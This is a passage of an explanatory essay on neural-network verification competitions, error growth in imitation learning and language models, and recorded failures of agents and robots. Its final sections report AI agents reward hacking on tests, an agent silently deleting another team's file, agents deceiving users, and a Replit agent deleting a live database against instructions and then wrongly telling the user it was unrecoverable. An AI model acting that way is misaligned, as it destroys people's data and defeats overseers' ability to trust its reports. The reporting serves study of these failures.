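When x is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active and y = x. When x is between 1 and 2, both are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The graph rises in a straight line and then runs level, with no jump between the two parts. Every ReLU network is a continuous function made of linear pieces like these, and each piece corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive neurons. Because the network is linear within each piece, a computer can easily find its largest and smallest values there.

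Verifying a continuous function becomes a discrete search over patterns of active and inactive neurons. The search is hard because a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But no known method finds one quickly for every network, and a method that did would also lead to quick solutions for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

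*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test networks that illustrate why verification is hard. The networks encode true-or-false formulas of the kind that SAT solvers work on. In one possible encoding, each input stands for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The condition "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, the specification also requires x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each input x. For inputs between 0 and 1, this is true only at 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every formula.

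### Bounding and splitting

Suppose we want to prove that y in the two-neuron network never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. The simplest method is to compute an interval for each neuron's output. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This interval is correct but too wide to prove that y stays at or below 1.5. Its upper bound combines the first neuron's value at x = 2 with the second neuron's value at x ≤ 1, and no single x gives both values.

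Linear bounds are written in terms of x. For x between 0 and 2, the first neuron equals x. The second neuron may be active or inactive, but its output lies between 0 and x/2. So y is at least x − x/2 = x/2 and at most x, which narrows its range to [0, 2].

Splitting the inputs at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on, gives the exact output range. In the lower half, y = x, which lies in [0, 1]. In the upper half, the linear formula gives y = 1. The combined range is therefore [0, 1]. Intervals alone would still give [0, 2] in the upper half, so the proof needs both the split and the linear formula.

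A better choice of line also works here. The line x − 1 never rises above the second neuron's graph, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, with no split needed. The leading tools adjust such lines automatically to get tight bounds. In larger networks the best lines usually still leave some slack, so the tools combine them with splitting in a method called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample by changing an input step by step to make the output worse.
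2. If the search fails, pass bounds through the network, layer by layer, for the whole region. If the resulting bounds on the output meet the specification, this region is finished.
3. Otherwise split the region, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating a neuron's active and inactive cases separately. Repeat the process on both parts.

The proof is complete when every part is finished. A single bound can cover very many patterns, so a tool rarely has to check more than a tiny fraction of them individually.

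### The competition results

VNN-COMP has compared these tools every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and scores zero if it reaches no conclusion.

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers tested the remaining tools on 25 sets of tasks, called benchmarks, of which 16 were regular and 9 extended. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular tasks, or 95 per cent, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Its results on seven of the 25 benchmarks are below. A network's parameters are the numbers set during training, mainly its weights.

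| Benchmark | Parameters | Tasks | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, small pictures | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| ReluSplitter, altered networks | 13,000 to 625,000 | 220 | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
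| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the tasks for the 138-million-parameter network allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few possible inputs. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain attention layers, whose curved functions are harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on how the tasks were selected. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks and left out pictures that a basic method could already verify.

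ReluSplitter shows that how hard a network is to verify depends on its structure as well as on what it computes. It rewrites a network so that the outputs stay the same but more neurons could be either active or inactive, which makes the proof harder.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94 per cent). Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds, but never splits a problem into smaller ones, solved 46 per cent, so nearly half of the tasks don't need the more advanced methods.

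α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in 2026 and Vibecheck gave none, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, many of them because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

One benchmark in 2025 avoided this problem because its designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 tasks. CORA nevertheless reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require tools to supply a certificate when they report that a specification holds, so anyone who relies on such a result has to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues list requiring certificates as a long-term goal.

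### When rounding breaks a proof

Many proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Consider this network for x between 0 and 7:

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic y = x, so y never exceeds 7. But many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 8 apart near 100,000,000. If x is 5, the computer rounds 100,000,005 to 100,000,008 and returns y = 8. The running network therefore violates the specification, even though the proof contains no mistake.

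Real networks seldom contain such huge constants, so their rounding errors are usually far smaller. These errors can still matter when an output is very close to the limit, and searches for counterexamples tend to find such outputs.

The order of additions also affects the result. A computer that keeps four digits calculates (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4 after adding it. It calculates 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. Different chips may add in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

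In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, checking counterexamples once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers across all tools from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which bases its "proofs" on samples and doesn't guarantee them. But NNV also fell from first place on the CIFAR-100 benchmark to a score of zero, because 19 of its 190 reported proofs now counted as wrong.

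A tolerance can lead a checker to accept a counterexample that doesn't break the specification. If the specification is "y is at most 7", a checker with a tolerance might accept an output of 6.9999995 as a violation, so a correct proof and an accepted counterexample could exist for the same task. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it breaks the specification with no tolerance allowed when the organisers run it on their reference software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle every borderline case, since the reference software rounds too.

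It is safer to account for rounding in the proof. The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and allow for the largest error the network's own arithmetic could make. The proof then has to leave a small margin between the output and the limit. PyRAT, which came third in both years, can compute bounds that remain valid under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

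### Certificates for pictures and sentences

A robustness certificate proves that a network gives the same label to every permitted variation of one input. For images, the usual specification lets each pixel value change by up to a fixed amount, ε. The permitted images form a box around the original, which suits bound propagation well.

Researchers can train networks to make these proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the full pixel range (0.8 per cent), labelled 83.5 per cent of the unaltered test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and stayed the same under every permitted change. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 (3.1 per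 cent), the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, the verifier ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 pictures, although it had 1,000 seconds for each.

A certificate of this kind covers tiny changes to every pixel but not a new viewpoint, which can change many pixels a lot. The MetaRoom benchmark deals with camera movement directly, but it permits only minute movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the proofs give little assurance about a robot whose camera shakes as it drives.

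Replacing one word with another is a jump, not a gradual change of, say, 0.8 per cent, and the possible replacements multiply. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, there are 6^20 versions, or about 4 million billion. A small edit can also change the meaning of a sentence. Adding the word "not" can reverse it, whereas a pixel change of 1/255 leaves a picture of a dog looking like a dog.

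The safeNLP benchmark turns checking a text classifier back into a problem about boxes. Its designers took sentences in which people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and others that ask for medical advice. They generated variations by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase whole sentences. Another model converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, they then drew the smallest box containing the lists for all its versions, and the verifier had to prove that a small classifier gave the same label to every point in the box.

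α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 tasks in 2025, but with only 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. The counterexamples are hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs have the opposite weakness, since a rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box. They also cover only the classifier, with its 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. An image certificate covers every picture that its specification allows, whereas these text certificates cover a region that only approximates the sentences people care about.

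### Closing the loop

A network that controls a machine affects its own later inputs. It reads the machine's state, chooses an action and usually holds that action until the next reading. A tool can verify this closed loop with reachability analysis, but at every reading it must first bound the actions the network could choose for any state in the current set. These bounds add to the over-approximation.

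The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition tested four tools on 12 such problems. Sasaki and colleagues report that the machines had at most 12 state variables and the controllers at most a thousand neurons. The tools proved, refuted and left undecided almost the same cases as in 2025.

One of the largest problems concerns a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Its 12 variables describe its position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and a network with three layers of 64 neurons controls it. It starts up to 0.4 metres from a reference point in each direction, with velocities of up to 0.4 metres per second. The goal is to bring it to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. CORA proved in 33 seconds that it gets there from every permitted start. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range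 was a hundredth as wide, which shrinks the six-dimensional starting set to a trillionth of its volume.

None of the tools tried on a spacecraft-docking problem could solve it, though it has only four variables. The spacecraft starts roughly 100 to 150 metres from its target, and for 40 seconds its speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its over-approximation of the reachable set grew too fast for it to prove that the speed stayed below the limit. JuliaReach found a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved. Nobody has shown that the controller is unsafe either, so its safety over the full range is unknown.

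Training can make a controller much easier to verify. In a navigation problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 seconds. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, and had to split the starting set repeatedly. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the second controller. This is just one pair of controllers, but it suggests that developers who want a proof should plan for it during training.

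### Nine networks for avoiding a collision

VerticalCAS is a simplified version of ACAS X in which nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, replace the table. Every second, the network for the current advisory chooses the next advisory, and the pilot complies by accelerating at some permitted rate.

In the competition problem, the pilot's aircraft is already descending, and the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The CORA and CROWN-Reach analyses covered a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together.

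| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Some of these violations would happen with any controller. The strongest permitted pull-up is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even with that pull-up, an aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second loses 57 − 21.5 = 35.5 feet in the first two seconds, so even from 133 feet it ends up only 97.5 feet above the other. An aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second from 129 feet ends up 99.5 feet above the other. The violation at 22.5 feet per second is more informative, because pulling up as hard as possible from the start would have kept the aircraft at least 105 feet apart.

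None of these violations is itself a near collision. In the model, the aircraft are 25 seconds from meeting horizontally at the start, so they still have 15 seconds left when the test ends. The proofs are also limited, because the tools checked only two fixed ways of choosing accelerations, while the full specification covers every permitted sequence.

### What the loop leaves out

Whether a controller can be proved to meet its specification can depend on how its timing is modelled. In a problem about balancing a pendulum, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can handle only controllers that respond continuously, and in that model the same controller moves the pendulum into the safe range too late. Each result is correct for its model, so an engineer has to know which model matches the real device.

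Another approach is to check the conditions on a Lyapunov function, which avoids following the system through many steps. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a controller, a Lyapunov function and a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane. Each task is to determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in a given region. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 tasks, proving that the conditions hold in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. But the model of the drone is a small neural network that approximates the equations of motion. To apply the proofs to those equations, someone would also have to bound the approximation error.

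### The distance to frontier models

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, almost 1,300 times as many, and developers now seldom publish the sizes of their leading models. The controllers in the closed-loop problems are far smaller than either. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. Judging by the title of a work that Ladner and colleagues cite, researchers have begun to develop methods for large GPT-type models, but the competition includes no such model.

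A language model also adds each token it generates to its input, so even a proof about how it chooses one token would cover only a single step in an answer that may take thousands of steps.

The lack of a specification is probably the harder problem. A short list of inequalities can express "the label stays the same for every picture in this box", but "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" would need a precise description of every relevant request, in any wording or language, and of every answer that counts as help. safeNLP had to approximate even the rewordings of a single sentence.

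Some useful rules for a language model are precise, such as "every reply must be a valid chess move", and checking the model's output is enough for these.

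## How small errors grow over many steps

Most AI systems act many times in a row, and each action starts from the results of the last. A test or proof that covers only one step therefore doesn't show how large a small error will become after a thousand steps.

Turing wrote that in the physical world, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He argued that small differences don't grow this way in a discrete-state machine, and that anyone who knows its present state reasonably accurately can predict its state any number of steps later. For example, if his clicking wheel stops two degrees from its proper position for state q1, it is still in q1.

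This works only for errors smaller than the gap between states. An error that turns one state into another can have any effect. If the number 5 is stored as 64 binary digits, for example, flipping the last digit changes it to 4, and flipping the first changes it to more than 9 billion billion. If the number determines which instruction a program runs next, even the change from 5 to 4 can make the program do something completely different. Someone who knew all but one of the Manchester computer's 165,000 or so binary digits would know it was in one of two states, but a second later those two states might have led to ones with little in common.

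### Two calculations over 100 steps

Suppose a program takes 100 steps, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that every step is right, leaving no error of any size, is 0.999^100, or 90.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is 9.5 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one error rises to 63 per cent.

A robot arm is usually slightly off at every step. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor r and then adds 1 millimetre. After n steps the error in millimetres is

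1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1).

| Factor r | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 1 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.6 cm | 1.2 m | 138 m |

If the factor r is below 1, the error settles at a fixed size, which is a simple case of stability. The error keeps growing when r is above 1, and greater precision helps little. For example, if the arm adds only 0.1 millimetres of error per step and r is 1.1, the error still reaches 13.8 metres after 100 steps. Making the arm ten times as precise delays the error from reaching a given size by only about 24 steps.

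### Learning by copying an expert

Researchers have studied this growth closely in imitation learning, where a policy learns from demonstrations by an expert, such as a person steering a robot arm. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to match the expert's actions in the recorded situations. The recordings contain only situations the expert got into. If a cloned driver drifts half a metre to the left, it may reach a position that no demonstration covers, and there it may drift further.

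Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps. To see where the square comes from, suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and the first mistake ruins that step and all later ones. The expected number of ruined steps is then at most

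ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2.

If ε is 0.001, the loss is about 5 steps in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the loss.

The loss grows more slowly if the policy can recover. If each mistake causes loss on at most three steps, for example, the expected loss is at most 3εH. One way to teach recovery is to let the policy act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, and add the answers to the training data. But an expert isn't always available.

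In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid any penalty for longer tasks. They used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Adding these losses over a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training accounts for entire runs.

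To see why this helps in the simplest case, suppose that neither the expert nor a candidate policy acts randomly, and that the policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 10 per cent of runs. The chance that none of 100 demonstrations would include a departure is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. A policy that matches every demonstration therefore probably departs from the expert in few runs of that length.

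The result holds only if the total reward for a run has a fixed upper limit, the policies under consideration include the expert's, and their complexity does not grow with the horizon, as it would if every step had its own policy. If each extra step can add reward, the loss for a non-random expert grows in proportion to the horizon. In experiments with an Atari game and a simulated walking robot, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not increase the loss when the total reward stayed on the same scale.

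### Two systems that look the same

These theorems depend on a policy usually matching the expert's action exactly. That is feasible for chess moves. But if an expert turns a steering wheel by 3.7 degrees and the policy turns it by 3.701, the actions don't match, however close they are.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially, even in problems that look easy. They made these assumptions:

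- The system is stable both without any control and under the expert's control.
- The expert's actions vary smoothly with the state and involve no randomness.
- The training program has only the expert's recorded runs. It doesn't know the system's equations and can't experiment.
- The learned policy is "simple": it depends only on the present state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness is the same in every state.

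For some problems of this kind, a policy can have a small error ε on the expert's runs, but its worst-case loss when used for H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H × ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A better method of learning from the same recordings doesn't help if the policy it produces is still simple.

The central idea of the proof is a pair of systems that the recordings can't tell apart. With convenient numbers in their construction, each system has two quantities, x and y, and the policy chooses a control u that changes x:

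- **System 1:** next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + u
- **System 2:** next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + u

Both systems are stable without control. System 1 is stable because a rise in x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back.

In the relevant demonstrations, x starts at zero and the expert sets u = −0.6y, which cancels the effect of y. So x stays at zero, and the recordings from both systems are identical. They don't show what the expert would do if x were not zero. In system 1 the expert would add −1.4x to the control, and in system 2 it would add 0.9x. Each correction would remove the error in its own system in one step.

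A policy that copies u = −0.6y also cancels the pull that kept system 1 stable, so the policy has to correct errors in x. Suppose it adds ax to the control, for some number a. Each step then multiplies an error in x by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. With a = −1.4, the policy removes the error in one step in system 1, but in system 2 the error more than doubles at every step. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15. In both systems, the error then grows more than a millionfold over 100 steps.

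The full construction includes another region that produces the first small error in x. There, the expert's actions follow a curve that no finite set of recordings determines exactly. A policy could keep the system stable by not copying u = −0.6y, but it would then make substantial errors in situations that the expert demonstrated. The ceiling in the theorem comes from this trade-off.

The result depends on the equations being unknown, because someone who knew which system they had could choose the right value of a. It is also a worst-case result. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous actions, but its loss didn't grow with the horizon.

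### Ways round the theorem

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested policies on a simulated system built from their proof. As training went on, ordinary behaviour cloning got worse at controlling the system, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands did better than every learned policy in the long run, because the stable system damped their effects.

Two methods that are more complicated than ordinary cloning did better. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them into an action over several steps. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once, and the system carries them out before the policy uses a new observation. Diffusion policies that used action chunking avoided exponential growth in error in the experiment.

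These methods can fall outside the theorem because their policies aren't simple in its sense. Suppose the next value of the error x is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, and nobody knows which. A policy can alternate between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x. This removes the error completely within two steps, though the first step may triple it. The policy depends on the step number as well as the state.

A policy could also choose between the two controls at random. The error then has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten steps, but if it does, it has grown 59,049-fold. The randomness depends on the state, because the possible outcomes of each step are further apart when x is larger.

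Better demonstrations are another solution. If the expert's runs are well spread over the surrounding states, they show how the expert recovers from small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning of smooth policies then avoids exponential growth, provided the expert keeps the system stable and the training error is small enough. In the example above, a few recordings with x away from zero would reveal which system it was.

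Without such data, no learning method works on certain systems that are unstable on their own. For these systems, the lower limit on the loss doubles with each step until it reaches a ceiling, even if the policy can be random, change abruptly or use its whole history.

### Why chunks work in practice

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. As a simplified example, suppose the system shrinks an error to 0.8 of its size at each step, but the policy doubles the error whenever it responds to a new observation. If the policy responds at every step, the error grows by a factor of 1.6 per step. If it responds every fifth step, the error is multiplied by 2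 × 0.8^5, or about 0.66, over the five steps, so it shrinks.

Many robot arms can meet the stability condition, because the policy only chooses target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. For systems that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend randomly disturbing the expert's actions in some demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The data then include examples of the expert recovering. Some demonstrations should stay undisturbed, because the disturbances also shift the robot away from its normal path.

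*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that chunks also help for other reasons. It compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates on simulated tasks, using the best settings for chunks and for fixed delays. Libero-90 is a set of 90 tasks, and the other two are single tasks.

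| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues explain that a delayed policy acts on observations from earlier in the run, when less error had built up. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so its success can't come from making fewer. They also found that human demonstrators often pause, for instance after reaching a drawer handle. A policy can often use an older observation to predict when the person would move on, which is harder from the present observation alone because it doesn't show how long the pause has lasted.

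A fixed delay isn't enough for Tool Hang. Choosing the delay at random at each step works nearly as well as chunks, probably because it combines predictions from several observations, so the policy depends less on any one of them.

Acting on old observations can be dangerous outside the benchmarks. If a robot performs ten actions a second and commits to chunks of ten, it can't respond for up to a second when a person steps in front of it, unless a separate safety system intervenes.

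Why diffusion policies succeed is also less clear than it once seemed. A common explanation was that they can represent several different ways of doing a task. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 28 benchmarks using flow policies, a closely related type. With the same networks for both, flow policies clearly beat ordinary regression on only a handful of high-precision tasks. On one of these, Tool Hang, the average success rate was 78 per cent for flow policies and 58 per cent for regression.

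Pan and colleagues then built a simpler policy that computes each action in two steps, with random noise added during training but not during use. It performed about as well as the flow policies, so the random gamble described above can't explain its success.

Engineers can replace continuous actions with a finite list of action tokens, but this doesn't automatically restore the better results for discrete actions, because rounding leaves an error that more demonstrations can't remove. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. Dividing each action's range into equal bins tends to preserve this gradual change better than a learned list of actions does.

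An average error can also hide the errors that matter most. An error of a millimetre makes little difference while an arm moves through open space, but it can keep a peg from entering a hole. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) therefore weights errors according to the criticality of each state, which is the largest loss that an action error of a given size could cause there.

### Do a language model's errors multiply?

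In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models have a similar inherent problem. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 per cent for 10,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to correct. The last assumption is the weakest, because a model can detect a wrong line in a calculation and redo it, and a separate checker can catch errors the model misses.

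Suppose a task has 100 stages and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Without correction, it completes the task correctly about 0.003 per cent of the time. Now suppose a reliable checker rejects every wrong result, and the model can try each stage up to five times. If the attempts are independent, a stage fails with probability 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, and the model completes the task 99.9 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts help less if the model keeps making the same mistake.

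Recent results show that very long answers don't have to fail. If the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been written in one pass without corrections, an even chance of success would have required an error rate of about one line in 25 million. That accuracy isn't necessary because Lean rejects faulty steps, which can then be fixed. The AI agents' proof about the xv6 operating system also depended on such checks.

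Both tasks are checkable, meaning a computer can judge with little computation whether a result is correct. Success on them doesn't show that a long legal opinion or a history book written by a model would be equally reliable. Robots also have fewer chances to try again, because some of their mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone, while a coding agent can restore a file to its earlier state.

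Theory supports part of LeCun's concern. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how closely a model's answers match the distribution of the text it learns from. If the type of model can represent that distribution exactly, training with log loss, the standard method, needn't make longer answers worse. If it can't, the same method may choose a model whose mismatch grows in proportion to the length of the answer, up to a maximum, even when a much better model of the same type exists.

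Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no method based on adding up separate losses for each token can avoid this growth in error in every case. Another method can, but it takes too much computation to be practical. The problem is realistic because no real model is likely to represent all human text exactly. However, text that doesn't match human writing isn't necessarily wrong. For example, a model can write a correct proof that no person would have written.

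## Recorded failures of software agents, robots and driverless cars

Recorded failures fit some of the expectations raised by Parnas's contrast between software and older machines, and contradict others. The contrast suggests that software will fail suddenly and without warning after a change that looks trivial, while a machine that moves smoothly will drift off course, giving people time to notice. Software failures should also be easier to reverse, because a programmer can restore a deleted file but nobody can undo a car crash.

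### The same planning problems with new names

Renaming everything in a planning problem does not change the problem. Corrêa and colleagues used this to test how language models plan. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, pushing boxes and delivering packages. The largest block-stacking tasks had 477 blocks. The models had to write out complete plans without using other software, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan.

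In a second version of each task, a random string replaced the name of every action, fact and object, so "drive" might become "qx7f" throughout. The legal steps and the shortest plan stayed the same. Conventional planners don't use the meanings of words, so their scores didn't change, but the language models solved fewer tasks:

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
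| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The words evidently help the models, as they might help a person, since "the truck is in Paris" is easier to remember than "zk4 p9 mm2". But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, depended on the words much less than the others. Without them, it lost 6 per cent of its solved tasks, while GPT-5 lost 26 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41 per cent. Developers have since released newer models, so the effect may now be smaller.

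Gemini's results suggest that it didn't succeed mainly by recognising familiar puzzles under their new names. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

These failures would be more dangerous without the plan validator VAL to filter them out. When a conventional planner fails, it usually runs out of time or memory and returns no plan, but a language model can return a plan of several hundred steps that looks fine but contains one illegal move.

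### Agents that cheat, and an agent that deleted live data

An agent that works on files and servers often has no equivalent of VAL, and it may be able to tamper with any check that exists. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the job properly. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Crossing a boundary the agent should have respected also counts as cheating.

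Cheating rates vary widely between models, even those from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

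Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so an agent with a low figure may still cheat often in one of them. An agent that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 per cent. If a company's work resembled that scenario, its agent would cheat in about one run in five.

In one test, an agent had to free up space in a cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. The agent would have met a specification that required only more free space in the cache than before. Such a specification would omit a necessary condition, as did the compression theorem that a program could satisfy without compressing anything.

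The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. It notes that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and can mislead users when success is hard to verify. Some agents do seem to conceal what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. People therefore can't rely on an agent's own report to warn them that something went wrong.

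In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted an app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The investor Jason Lemkin was building the app with the agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse it, but he tried the ordinary rollback function and got the data back.

This case fits the expected pattern for software quite well. A few characters of text caused the damage, and there was no half-deleted stage at which Lemkin could have stepped in. He recovered the data because a copy existed. If the agent had also been able to delete the backups, or had emailed the records to a stranger, a rollback wouldn't have helped.

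### Robot arms in simulation and in reality

Engineers test robot arms largely in simulation, because a computer can run thousands of trials overnight and reset the objects instantly. Lazzati and colleagues, for instance, reported success rates for action chunks on simulated tasks. How well such results carry over to a real arm depends on what the simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

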